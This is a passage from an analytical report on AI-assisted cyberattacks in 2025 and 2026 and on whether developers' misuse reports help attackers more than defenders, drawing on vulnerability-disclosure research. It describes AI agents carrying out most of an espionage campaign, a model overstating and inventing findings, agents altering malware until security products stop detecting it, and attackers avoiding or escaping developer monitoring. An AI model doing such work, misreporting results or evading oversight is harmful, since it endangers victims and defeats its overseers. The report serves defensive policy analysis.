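In the study, the least skilled users worked with about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled with about 20. Guru and colleagues think that five years ago, using 16 techniques might have suggested a well-resourced operation. If so, AI has let beginners attempt many more techniques, which fits trials that found it narrows the gap between novices and experts. But asking a model for help with a technique doesn't show that the user made it work on a real target, and the comparison with five years ago is the team's impression, not a measurement.

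### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

One account in the study received the maximum score of 100. It belonged to a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The company had already described the group's campaign in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which called the group Chinese, state-sponsored and well resourced. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days investigating it and banning accounts. The report's omissions later led to a separate dispute.

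The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins. In at least some of them, the AI carried out most steps of the attack, from studying the target to stealing data and sorting it by its intelligence value.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from studying a target to attacking it. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In an earlier case, from the summer of 2025, people directed the attack throughout.

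The share of work done by AI doesn't measure uplift, because the attackers might have been able to do that work themselves. The group probably had people who could have done it more slowly, and it relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available security software. The AI clearly provided labour. If people do 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations.

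The real gain was probably smaller, because someone had to check the model's findings. The model often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported stolen logins that didn't work and "discoveries" that were public information. If an agent reported 20 stolen logins and each took ten minutes to test, checking them would take over three hours, far more than the few minutes a person needs to approve a step. Anthropic calls this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

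The 80% to 90% figure is also an estimate, based on the speed, number and pattern of requests to Claude. Anthropic could see the AI's work well, but not any meetings, planning or checks that took place elsewhere, so people may have done a larger share than the estimate suggests.

Whether the AI raised the success rate is even less clear. If a handful means four or five, the group got into roughly 15% of its targets. Nobody outside the group knows how often it gets into similar organisations without AI. The AI could have raised the success rate, left it unchanged, or even lowered it if false reports wasted the operators' time. It probably did greatly increase the number of targets.

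Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups can now potentially carry out large attacks like GTG-1002's. That campaign is weak evidence for this, because professionals ran it. GAO describes a more relevant case from February 2026, in which a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack and reportedly compromised several devices. The attacker used stolen logins, and the devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. The case suggests that AI can help a beginner reach more victims, at least when the victims are poorly protected, but it doesn't show that a beginner can do what GTG-1002 did.

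The campaign also shows a weakness in ranking attackers by the number of techniques they use. GTG-1002 used 30, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts in the study and fewer than some low-risk ones, so a count alone would rank the group as fairly ordinary. It was distinctive because the AI linked the steps and decided what to do next, and MITRE ATT&CK has no category for that.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

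For most of 2026, officials expected a wave of AI attacks that they had not yet observed. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the head of the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws vendors were finding.

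Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin reports that organisations in several sectors described incidents where attackers used agent software built for authorised security testing. The attackers combined it with cheap open models or with closed models they accessed through illegal resellers.

Both statements can be true, because AI-assisted attacks can rise without a rise in attacks overall. Suppose there are 100 attacks a month and AI plays a part in 5 of them. If criminals adopt agents and AI then plays a part in 30 of the 100, AI-assisted attacks have increased sixfold, but the number of victims is the same. Alternatively, the total may have risen and the NCSC's earlier information may have been a few weeks old. It is hard to tell which explanation is right, because "marked" isn't a number.

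Some of the rise may also be AI use that investigators could recognise for the first time. The NCSC says the agents are noisy and easy to detect, so an attacker who runs one in 2026 leaves far more evidence than one who used a chat assistant to fix a script in 2025. The NCSC warns that future agents may be built for stealth, in which case the count could fall while the use of AI grows.

When the NCSC judged that the tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability", it assumed that the attacker already had access to them. Someone who could not operate the tools by hand may still gain a lot when an agent operates them.

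AI agents can also create new victims by finding old weaknesses. The NCSC points out that an agent can find in minutes a forgotten digital key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Any competent intruder who found the key could have used it, but if nobody else would have looked, the break-in would not have happened without the agent.

Google's findings are similar. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the company's threat analysts saw criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups using agents in live intrusions. The intruders still relied on weaknesses such as stolen logins and unpatched systems, but the agents were much faster. Google says the agents gave up stealth for speed, as the NCSC also describes.

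Google also reported that it had, for the first time, seen attackers use AI to find and exploit flaws "without a human in the loop". Its analysts found a server, accidentally left open, that held data stolen from victims and an automated system for turning newly published security fixes into attacks on popular web applications.

This evidence is unusually direct because it comes from an attacker's own machine rather than a developer's logs or a victim's memory. However, the automated system may not have stolen all of the data, since its settings described it as a pilot and the server also held more conventional attack scripts. Fixes for the flaws were already available, so victims who had installed them promptly should have been safe from this method, although that may now mean installing them within hours.

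Google's count of previously unknown flaws under attack also rose, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 22 in August 2026. The rise is unlikely to be chance alone, but it compares a single month with a yearly average. AI may not be the cause, since better monitoring could also have raised the count. Google also describes many AI-written exploits that don't work, so a count of published exploits would be an even poorer guide to successful attacks.

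Switzerland confirmed its first cases in the same month. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports five confirmed attacks by AI agents, four of which succeeded. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity and water suppliers. Two of those three succeeded, with no major disruption reported.

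Four out of five almost certainly overstates how often the attacks succeed, because the victims came forward voluntarily and organisations are more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. If the same agents had also failed against 1,000 other Swiss companies that reported nothing, the count would still be four out of five. The Swiss agency also said that the number of AI attack tools openly available online had nearly doubled since October, but the number of tools could double without any increase in victims.

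The cases confirm that agents can break into real organisations, including important ones, which tests on a cyber range could not show. An Italian government bulletin, also reported by The Hacker News, adds some evidence on scale. In cases the Italian response team observed directly, agents broke into a large number of systems within a few hours. A human team could presumably have broken into any one of those systems, but breaking into so many that quickly would have taken a lot of people.

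### The NCSC's December assessment

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on 1 December, says that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for all organisations. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some UK company networks, especially those that don't meet basic security standards. The agency added that such attacks would probably be detectable, and that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

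The December warning is stronger than the November statement issued a week earlier. It responded to the Zero Energy test of advanced closed models with their safeguards off, whereas the November statement was about attacks that had already happened, mostly with cheap or resold models. The NCSC cautioned that the test didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

Evidence from recorded attacks lags behind evidence from tests. An attack in October may involve an open-weight model from the summer, investigators may need weeks to work out what happened, and the public account comes later still. The NCSC's statement that attackers have gained no new capability is therefore good evidence about the models they were using in the autumn, but much weaker evidence about models that most of them couldn't yet use.

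### How the 2025 forecast has held up

The evidence of autumn 2026 allows an early check on the forecast to 2027 that the NCSC published in May 2025.

| Forecast in May 2025 | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI improves existing methods and does not create new kinds of attack | Both the NCSC and Google describe familiar weaknesses, exploited faster |
| Attackers exploit newly announced flaws even sooner; the gap is already down to days | Google found a system that automates this; the NCSC advises fixing internet-facing systems within hours |
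| Skilled criminals sell AI tools as a service, which helps novices from a low base | Attackers use openly available agents, with open models or resold access |
| Fully automated, advanced attacks are unlikely, and skilled people stay involved | Agents run whole stages, and sometimes whole simple attacks, without people |

The first two forecasts have done well. The third was right that access would spread but may have overestimated how much criminals would need to build or buy. Much of the software was free and made for legitimate testers.

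Whether the fourth holds depends on what counts as "advanced". The Italian cases seem to have run from start to finish without a person directing each step, but they used known flaws, configuration mistakes and stolen logins. GTG-1002 was more ambitious, but people approved its main steps. So no recorded case clearly contradicts the forecast, although the Zero Energy results make it look much less certain than it did in 2025. The forecast included a warning that "technical surprise is likely".

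The recorded attacks suggest that ordinary criminals can gain a lot from using AI to do simple things many more times. The NCSC expected that only highly capable states would get the full potential out of AI, and that may still be true of the most sophisticated espionage.

The NCSC's newer assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), looks ahead to 2028. According to the agency's annual review, it is "highly likely" that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in their cyber operations by then. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the agency also thinks attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. According to the NCSC's account of the autumn attacks, something like this had already begun in 2026.

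### Was AI behind 84% of ransomware attacks?

In October 2026, CBS News published *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. "Linked" could mean that an agent carried out the attack, that a criminal used a chatbot to write one email, or only that the victim suspected AI.

The 84% figure probably comes from a survey. At about the same time, Semperis, a company that sells protection for the systems that control logins, published its annual ransomware report and announced an increase in AI-driven attacks (Semperis, 2026). Its *Ransomware Risk Report* describes the annual study as one of IT and security professionals. Semperis is the likely source because the timing and subject match. If so, the 84% reflects what people at the affected organisations reported, rather than what investigators established case by case.

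Victims are often poorly placed to know whether an attacker used AI. They can't tell from a fluent email whether AI or a fluent criminal wrote it. They may also prefer to blame an advanced AI rather than a basic security failure, such as an old password.

An earlier figure raises similar doubts. Security Boulevard's *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) reported MIT Sloan research which found that attackers had used AI in 80.8% of 2,811 ransomware cases, or about 2,270. Confirming AI use in each of those cases would take a huge amount of work, and many would contain no evidence of it, because AI-written text and code carry no reliable mark. The figure is therefore more precise than the evidence could support. The 80.8% and 84% figures also probably come from different methods, so they are not good evidence of a trend.

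Even if AI played a part in 84% of ransomware attacks, we could learn almost nothing from that figure about how much difference it made.

| If the criminals had not had AI | Attacks without AI | Increase due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 84 attacks would have happened anyway | 100 | None |
| Half of the 84 would have happened anyway | 58 | 72% |
| None of the 84 would have happened | 16 | 525% |

The headline would be the same in all three cases. Similarly, a survey could truthfully link word processors to nearly all office fraud.

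*Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) reports on a survey that asked a better question, because it was about the difference AI made. But victims can't observe how the same attack would have gone without AI, so they had to guess. Their answers are useful as a record of what defenders believe, but for little else.

The NCSC's figures on how attacks begin don't settle how much AI helps attackers either. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations started in one of four familiar ways: flaws in internet-facing software, phishing, misuse of real accounts, or exploiting services for remote access. An AI agent can use any of the four, so AI could have been involved in most of these incidents or in hardly any.

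Investigators could learn more by asking how long intruders took to get from the first machine to the stolen data, how many victims each gang had, and how both figures changed after the gang started using AI. They already have some of this information. If a gang went from 10 victims a month to 40 soon after it adopted agents, while similar gangs without agents stayed at 10, that would be much stronger evidence of uplift than any share of attacks "linked" to AI.

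## What a misuse report tells attackers and defenders

AI developers and security firms know more about recorded attacks than they publish. Anthropic says on its *Threat Intelligence* page that it regularly publishes reports on attackers' methods in order to make advanced models safer. How much such a report helps an attacker depends on which details it includes.

### Six kinds of information

| Information | What an attacker could gain | What a defender could gain | How soon it goes stale |
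|---|---|---|---|
| That a use is possible | An idea, and a reason to spend time on it | A reason to prepare and to ask for a budget | Within months for attackers, as others find the same idea |
| Who did it, and to whom | Little, though the group learns that someone has identified it | A sense of whether similar organisations are at risk | Slowly, because groups tend to keep their interests |
| The stages involved | An outline to imitate, including where people were still needed | Knowledge of where to watch for an intruder | Slowly, though the AI's share of the work changes with each new model |
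| Code or prompts | Something to copy, which saves the most work | Material for testing defences and writing detection rules | When someone fixes the weakness, which may be days or never |
| Indicators of compromise | Almost nothing, except for the group that has to replace them | A way to check whether the same group got in | Days or weeks for network addresses, often much longer for file fingerprints |
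| How the misuse was detected | Knowledge of what to avoid | A method that other developers can use | As soon as attackers adapt |

Attackers often already know that an attack is possible. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, NYU researchers had automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a public version of ChatGPT before Anthropic described the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. Anthropic's report added that something similar had worked against real targets, which might persuade a cautious group to try it.

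Code and prompts differ from the rest of a misuse report because readers can use them directly. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards may stop working once the developer reads the report and fixes the weakness. But the developer can't update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a prompt that works on one could keep working for years.

Indicators of compromise go out of date fastest. Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues matched indicators from two leading security firms against about a year of traffic records from government networks (*Can IOCs Impose Cost?*, 2025). Of the indicators that appeared in the traffic, 81% appeared only before the firms published them. Half had last appeared at least 27 days before publication. An organisation that used the published indicators only to block new connections would have missed most of the activity. It could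 still have found past break-ins by searching its old records, if it had kept them long enough.

Some indicators last longer than others. A study from SANS, a security training organisation, found that internet domains used by the Russian espionage group APT29 lasted a median of 40 days. File fingerprints lasted far longer than domains for all three groups in the study, but network addresses changed too quickly to be worth including.

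### Trend Micro's test

Security firms have published detailed analyses of malicious software for years, assuming that building working malware from them takes a lot of skill. In 2025 the security company Trend Micro tested whether AI had changed this. In *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, Flores, Huq and colleagues gave an AI coding assistant one of the company's posts about the tools of the espionage group Earth Alux and tried to build similar tools.

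The model's code resembled the original to the extent that the post described it. The code was incomplete, and finishing it still took technical skill. The team observed that more detailed reports help models write more accurate code.

Robert McArdle, a research director at Trend Micro, made the remaining work sound smaller, saying in ITPro's *Hackers are using AI to dissect threat intelligence reports* that the result needed "a little bit of tweaking" and that the AI had saved a lot of work. Both descriptions may be fair, since a small correction for a malware researcher could stop a beginner. The test included no beginners, so it can't show how far one would have got.

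Flores and colleagues also didn't report a baseline run without the post, so the published result mixes what the post contributed with what the model already knew. As an invented example, suppose the model could reproduce 60% of the tool's features with the post and 40% from a one-line description of what such tools do. The post would then be responsible for only 20 of those 60 percentage points.

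The test covered a single post and a single AI set-up, and was run by employees of the company that had analysed the original. It shows what an AI could do with a report, but doesn't show that criminals were doing the same. ITPro's headline goes further than this evidence, because McArdle describes the experiment as the company's own idea. Flores and colleagues report that several leaked discussions from the Conti ransomware gang are about such posts, which is better evidence that attackers read them.

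Trend Micro's test probably understates the current risk in one respect. It used a model from 2025, and RAND's retest showed that agents have become much more capable since then. An agent that can run its own code and fix the errors may need less help to finish a copy, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with such an agent.

McArdle advises telling readers that an attack is happening, what they need to defend themselves and how the attack fits into the wider picture, but not always explaining the low-level code from start to finish. Trend Micro also recommends that publishers test how someone could misuse a description before they release it. It does not want firms to stop publishing, and says the benefits to defenders "significantly outweigh the risks". That may well be right, but the experiment measured only the risk, and Trend Micro's business depends partly on such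 research.

Following the advice would make some defenders' work harder. Most organisations don't need to know how each part of a malicious program works, because they rely on security products to recognise it. The people who build those products sometimes do, and with a less detailed post they would have to repeat the analysis or get it some other way.

Copying can also mislead investigators who identify a group by the features of its software, because someone who reproduces those features from a published post can make an attack look like that group's work. heise online's *Vibe malware* concludes that such copying mainly appeals to groups that want to leave a false trail, not to newcomers. This fits the result, since a group able to finish the code could probably also write its own. Flores and colleagues think investigators can avoid the mistake by also considering a group's aims, victims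 and infrastructure.

### Who copies a published attack

Trend Micro's test does not show whether people would bother to copy an attack. Some evidence comes from an online game in which players tried to trick each other's AI models into giving access to a virtual bank account. Each player could read the full text of every attack on their own account, so the game's records show what people do with a working attack once they have it.

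In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 563,349 attack records. When an attack beat a player, that player used it against someone else within a week in 10.0% of cases. The rate was 0.03% for similar attacks that were circulating at the time but had never reached the player. Players rarely reused attacks that had failed, even when the model's reply had looked like a success.

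The players also used what they read to defend themselves. When players returned within a week of a break-in, they changed their defence 78% of the time and used the same kind of attack on others 45% of the time. After a change, the success rate of that kind of attack against them fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other players.

Players who were already attacking others did most of the copying. Of the 3,244 players who attacked others, only 6 began by copying an attack they had received. Players who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week were much more likely to reuse a successful attack than a failed one, but among those who had made none, the difference was only 0.4 percentage points.

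The 10% figure should not be applied to AI misuse reports, because the game rewarded attacks, nobody risked prison, and each text was a complete attack that anyone could paste. A report that describes an attack's stages in general terms gives readers much less they can use. For this reason, Chen and colleagues suggest describing a technique without publishing the full text, but they did not test whether this would reduce copying.

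Research on criminals also gives little reason to expect reports to create many new ones. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied criminal forums and chat channels using a collection of more than 100 million posts. They found that people with little skill got little use out of AI coding tools, because ready-made scripts were already available. Newcomers also valued the company and identity that came with learning to hack, which a report can't provide. The study came out in March 2026, before the rise in agent use that autumn, so it may underestimate what a beginner can now do. Even so, a beginner who can easily find ready-made tools has little reason to build one from a report.

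A report that contains a working method therefore seems more likely to help existing attackers than to recruit new ones. That means fewer people benefit, but they are the people most able to use the method.

### The dispute over the GTG-1002 report

Anthropic's November 2025 report on GTG-1002 divided the attack into six phases and explained what the AI and its human operators did in each. It identified the victims only by sector and the attackers' software only by type. It included no indicators of compromise, code or prompts.

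Several security specialists thought the report left out the information defenders needed. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted one consultant who called it "90% Flex 10% Value" because it promoted what Anthropic's AI could do without giving defenders a single indicator. Another specialist, who writes as djnn, listed what a threat report normally contains, such as internet domains, file fingerprints and the names of the attackers' tools, and found none of it. The researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing products already detected the techniques.

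Some critics also questioned Anthropic's motive. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta released open-weight models, so he also had a stake in how they were regulated. Neither company's interest settles whether the attack happened as described.

Anthropic said it published the case to help industry, governments and researchers strengthen their defences. It had also notified the authorities, industry partners and some of the affected organisations. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms and research labs with which it has information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release the indicators publicly.

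So Anthropic had indicators and chose not to publish them. This probably did little to help or hinder copying, because an old server address is no use to another criminal. Publishing them would have shown the original group which of its resources Anthropic knew about, but the group's accounts had been gone for weeks by then, so it already had good reason to assume that Anthropic had seen a lot.

Defenders lost something by not getting the attackers' server addresses and tool names, but perhaps less than the critics implied. SC Media's column *Anthropic's AI disclosure* pointed out that about two months passed between detection and publication. If GTG-1002 changed its servers as quickly as the attackers in Bouwman and colleagues' data, most of the addresses would have been useless for blocking by November. Organisations outside Anthropic's network of partners could still have searched their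 September records for them. The tool names would have helped less, since authorised testers use the same software and a match would often be a false alarm.

Publishing indicators would also have let outsiders check the story. The SC Media column noted that no government or victim had yet confirmed it and that Anthropic had not explained how it identified the group. Klein later gave CyberScoop some of the reasons for the attribution: the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese operations, its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security, and it mostly kept office hours and took weekends off. He said there was other evidence he couldn't share.

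Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but also asked for prompts, code samples and details of where the AI had failed and how often people had to step in. Prompts and code would have been the most useful parts for someone copying the attack. Failure rates carry much less risk because they don't give anyone a working method. Anthropic could have published them to help defenders judge whether a less capable group could do the same.

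Klein said the hardest part for the attackers was building the software that directed the AI, and that people had to do it. Anthropic described what this software did but didn't release it, so in November 2025 a reader who wanted to imitate the campaign still had to do most of the difficult work.

Forrester, a research and advisory firm, defends publishing misuse reports in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*. It argues that only the companies running the models can see this kind of misuse, so defenders would have no evidence of it without those companies' reports. It adds that security teams can use the reports to argue for funding and plan exercises. It accepts that the reports are marketing, designed to show customers that the company caught and stopped the attackers.

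Forrester is right that the evidence is hard to get elsewhere. But if only one company can see what happened, outsiders have more reason to want something they can check. Forrester also thinks it unfair to hold AI developers to the standards of the best security firms. That was reasonable for companies new to this work, though The Stack notes that OpenAI had mapped attackers' behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK in a report the month before. The security company Volexity had also published indicators for a suspected Chinese group that used AI.

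Anthropic has since changed its practice. Its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, includes indicators for several cases and says the company has a responsibility to disclose malicious use. It also describes some attackers' methods at greater length than the GTG-1002 report did. Defenders can check more of it than of the earlier report, but attackers can probably learn more from it too.

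### When a report reveals how attackers were caught

Some attackers look for reports about themselves. MITRE added this behaviour to its ATT&CK catalogue in September 2025 as *Search Threat Vendor Data*. The entry gives the example of UNC3886, a group that has replaced published indicators, sometimes in less than a week. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hackers Exploit Threat Intel Platforms For Phishing* describes attackers who registered several accounts on a security research platform within hours of a blog post about related activity.

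Attackers who read a report don't always change much in response. Milenkoski, Madabushi and Kinion found in *Contagious Interview* that the same North Korea-aligned attackers knew defenders could detect their infrastructure but made only limited changes to it. The attackers may have found it easier to replace what they lost than to hide it better.

Even when attackers respond to a publication, it can help defenders, because rebuilding takes time that the attackers would have spent on victims. AI may shorten that time. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware. When the products did, the agents changed the malware until it was no longer recognised. The group learned of each detection from the products themselves, so withholding indicators from published reports would hardly have slowed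 it down. MITRE advises building defences that don't depend on such indicators.

Revealing how a developer detects misuse could do more lasting damage. Anthropic's GTG-1002 report says that the sustained attack eventually triggered detection, and that the requests came faster than people could have made them. An attacker who scaled back to avoid detection would lose some of the speed that made the AI useful. Publishing exactly what a monitoring system flags would be worse, because an attacker might then be able to avoid detection with almost no effort.

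Attackers could also move to a model that nobody monitors. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that attackers will leave developers' services if open-weight models become about as cost-effective, if safeguards become too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best models. The first condition may already hold for at least some attacks, since Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as a tightly restricted Anthropic model in AISI's tests.

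A misuse report probably adds only a little to these reasons. An attacker whose account has been closed already knows the developer was watching, so the report mainly informs other attackers, and even they could guess that a large company keeps logs. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she found it odd for a Chinese state group to use a monitored American model, and concluded that it wanted to be seen. The group may instead have wanted the best model it could get, or expected to avoid detection for longer.

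If attackers did leave monitored models, defenders would lose their most detailed source of evidence. Suppose, in an invented example, that 60 of 100 attackers use monitored models and developers catch half of them, or 30. If 20 of the 60 then move to open-weight models, developers will catch 20. Reported misuse will have fallen by a third, but there will still be 100 attackers, and investigators will be able to study the 20 who moved only through the traces they leave on victims' systems.

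Many attackers stayed, or at least came back, after Anthropic published its GTG-1002 report. Ten months later, Anthropic was still finding espionage groups and criminals on its services. Some used access keys stolen from its customers, so the activity appeared to come from those customers, who were also billed for it. Anthropic can't tell from its logs how many attackers left.

### No direct before-and-after evidence

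No published study appears to measure attacks or copying before and after an AI misuse report. Bouwman and colleagues come closest, but they studied ordinary indicators. They found that the chance of seeing a given indicator on a given day was 3.2 percentage points lower after publication.

Publication may not have caused even this modest drop. Activity had peaked about 30 days before the indicators came out and was already falling, so it might have kept falling anyway. Bouwman and colleagues say that a causal claim would require publishing a random subset of the indicators and withholding the rest. Their study also measures only whether attackers abandon exposed resources, not whether other attackers copy them.

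It is just as hard to blame a report for a later rise in attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic predicted that the techniques it was describing would spread. In September 2026 it said that GTG-1002's way of operating had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated. But the same ten months also brought better models, free software that automates attacks in much the same way, and a trade in stolen access to AI services. Any of these could have caused the spread, even if no attacker had read the report.

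Timing makes the comparison harder. Developers tend to publish when they notice something new, and by then it is often already growing. Suppose they detect 10 attacks in the first month, 20 in the second and 40 in the third, publish a report, and then detect 80 in the fourth. Detections doubled after the report, but they had also doubled in each of the two months before it. The report may also have taught other investigators what to look for, so they found attacks they would otherwise have missed.

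Looking for copied details would be more informative than counting attacks. The code in Trend Micro's test resembled the original only where the post had described it. If later attacks by unrelated groups shared an earlier attack's published features but none of its unpublished ones, that would suggest the groups had learned from the report. This method would work best for unusual features that two groups are unlikely to invent separately.

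AI developers could also compare methods they have published with similar ones they detected at the same time but kept private. If the published methods then spread faster among unrelated accounts, the reports would be a plausible cause. The comparison would be fairest if developers chose at random which cases to publish, because they now pick the most notable ones, and those might spread faster anyway. But a developer could hardly withhold a warning at random if people needed it to protect themselves.

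## What research on publishing software flaws predicts

Nobody has measured how AI misuse reports affect the number of attacks, but researchers have studied a similar choice for more than twenty years. Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software can publish it, which alerts both users and attackers, or tell only the software's maker and wait for a fix. Specialists, who call this vulnerability disclosure, have long debated it, and a few have counted attacks before and after publication.

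As a compromise, finders usually tell the software's maker about a flaw privately and allow a fixed period, often 90 days, for a patch (an update that removes the flaw). The details then become public.

The comparison with misuse reports is imperfect because not everything in a misuse report can be patched. If a web server has a flaw, its maker can write one update that protects everyone who installs it. A misuse report might describe a criminal who used an agent to try stolen passwords at hundreds of companies. The AI developer can ban the account, and each company can require a second login step, but the method will still work with other models and against companies without that step. Some parts of a misuse report are more like an ordinary flaw, such as a prompt that the developer of a closed model can block for every user at once.

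### When secrecy works

Computer security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, yet soldiers don't publish maps of their minefields. Swire (2004), a US law professor, explains in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* how both can be right. He sorts disclosures into four cases by how much they would help attackers and how much they would help defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
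|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain, such as facts that anyone can look up | Open source, such as program code that outsiders can check for mistakes |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military, such as the position of a minefield | Information sharing, such as a warning about a current attack |

A detailed misuse report is usually a case of information sharing, because both attackers and defenders can learn from it. This is the hardest case to judge, since whether publishing does more good than harm depends on which side learns more.

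An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), uses the example of a pit hidden under leaves. The pit may stop the first trespasser, but if that trespasser survives and tells others, they will walk around it. Attackers can test computer defences repeatedly with little effort and share what they learn, so hiding how the defences work rarely helps for long. Surveillance is an exception, because a burglar may never notice a hidden camera.

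An AI developer's monitoring is a bit like both, because attackers can't see it but can open a new account and try something different after a ban. So keeping detection methods secret probably gains the developer some time, but not permanent protection.

Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many of them, when nobody can inform them without also informing attackers, and when nobody can order them to act. Potential victims of hacking fit this description well, but AI developers don't, because there are few of them and they can talk privately. Millions of organisations could benefit from a published account of the weaknesses an agent exploited, whereas publishing the prompt would mainly help a handful of companies.

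Applying the model requires estimating how much attackers learn from each attack. Adam Shostack, a security specialist, replied in *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) that this is harder than Swire allowed, and Swire agreed that it is often hard. It is also unclear what attackers already know. Shostack pointed out that information moves through public channels, restricted sharing groups and an underground market whose quality is hard to judge. Swire answered that there is less reason for secrecy if attackers need only enough information to get started and can work out the rest by trial and error.

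### Who would know anyway, and who could use it

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) developed a more detailed framework for AI research. They wrote it after OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, over fears of misuse. Many critics of the delay borrowed arguments from software security, and Shevlane and Dafoe wanted to know whether those arguments applied to AI.

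Shevlane and Dafoe first consider whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication, which they call counterfactual possession. Attackers might discover it themselves or hear it from each other. Another researcher might also publish it soon, but Shevlane and Dafoe think publishers should ignore this possibility, because if everyone reasons that someone else will publish anyway, everyone publishes. They suggest that publishers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Companies that measure a new model only against their competitors' models run into the same problem.

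Shevlane and Dafoe consider counterfactual possession likely for software flaws, since there is a constant supply of flaws to find. This may be true of flaws in general, but any particular flaw is unlikely to be found twice. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that other people independently find only about 5.7% of privately held, undisclosed flaws each year. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw during a 90-day wait is about 1.4%. The chance should be far higher for an idea such as "use an agent to look for stolen passwords", which is much easier to think of than a particular flaw is to find.

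To use a published report, attackers have to notice it, understand it, and find enough detail in it to act on. A report that leaves out the difficult engineering is of little use to a beginner, but Trend Micro's attempt to rebuild malicious software from a blog post suggests that AI may be changing this. Attackers can also use defensive knowledge, for example by reading how a detection system works in order to avoid it.

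Publication mostly helps people with intermediate skills, because beginners can't apply the knowledge and experts would have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range a "Goldilocks zone". Working exploit code extends the zone to less skilled people, because they can run it without understanding it.

Shevlane and Dafoe also ask what defenders already know and can use, and how many more people would work on a solution after publication. But a practical solution also has to exist. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have been expensive and inconvenient. Software flaws, by contrast, can often be removed completely with a patch that is easy to write.

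The last factor is how fast the solution spreads. A website's owner can fix a flaw for every visitor immediately, and much software updates itself, but someone has to replace a lock by hand. Social habits are harder still to change. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. The fraud exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software patch can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases in AI research, and more often than in computer security.

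AI-assisted hacking falls somewhere between the two fields. The agents in the recorded attacks of 2026 mostly exploited unpatched software, weak configurations and stolen logins. Good defences against all three exist, so the main problem is how quickly organisations adopt them. Deceptive messages are closer to the fake phone call, because no software update stops people from trusting a well-written email.

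### How many attackers already know

An invented example shows how these factors combine. Suppose there are 100 possible attackers, and each one who knows a technique makes 10 attempts, of which 10% succeed. After someone publishes the technique, a quarter of the attackers who didn't know it start using it. Defenders also respond, which lowers everyone's success rate to 8%.

breaches = attackers who use the technique × attempts × chance of success

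| Attackers who already know | Attackers who join on average | Breaches without publication | Breaches with publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 | 80 | 68 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 10 | 26 |

Publishing the report prevents 12 breaches if 80 attackers already know the technique, but causes 16 additional breaches if only 10 know it and defenders respond in the same way. The break-even point is 50, so in this example publication is worthwhile if more than half of the attackers already know the technique.

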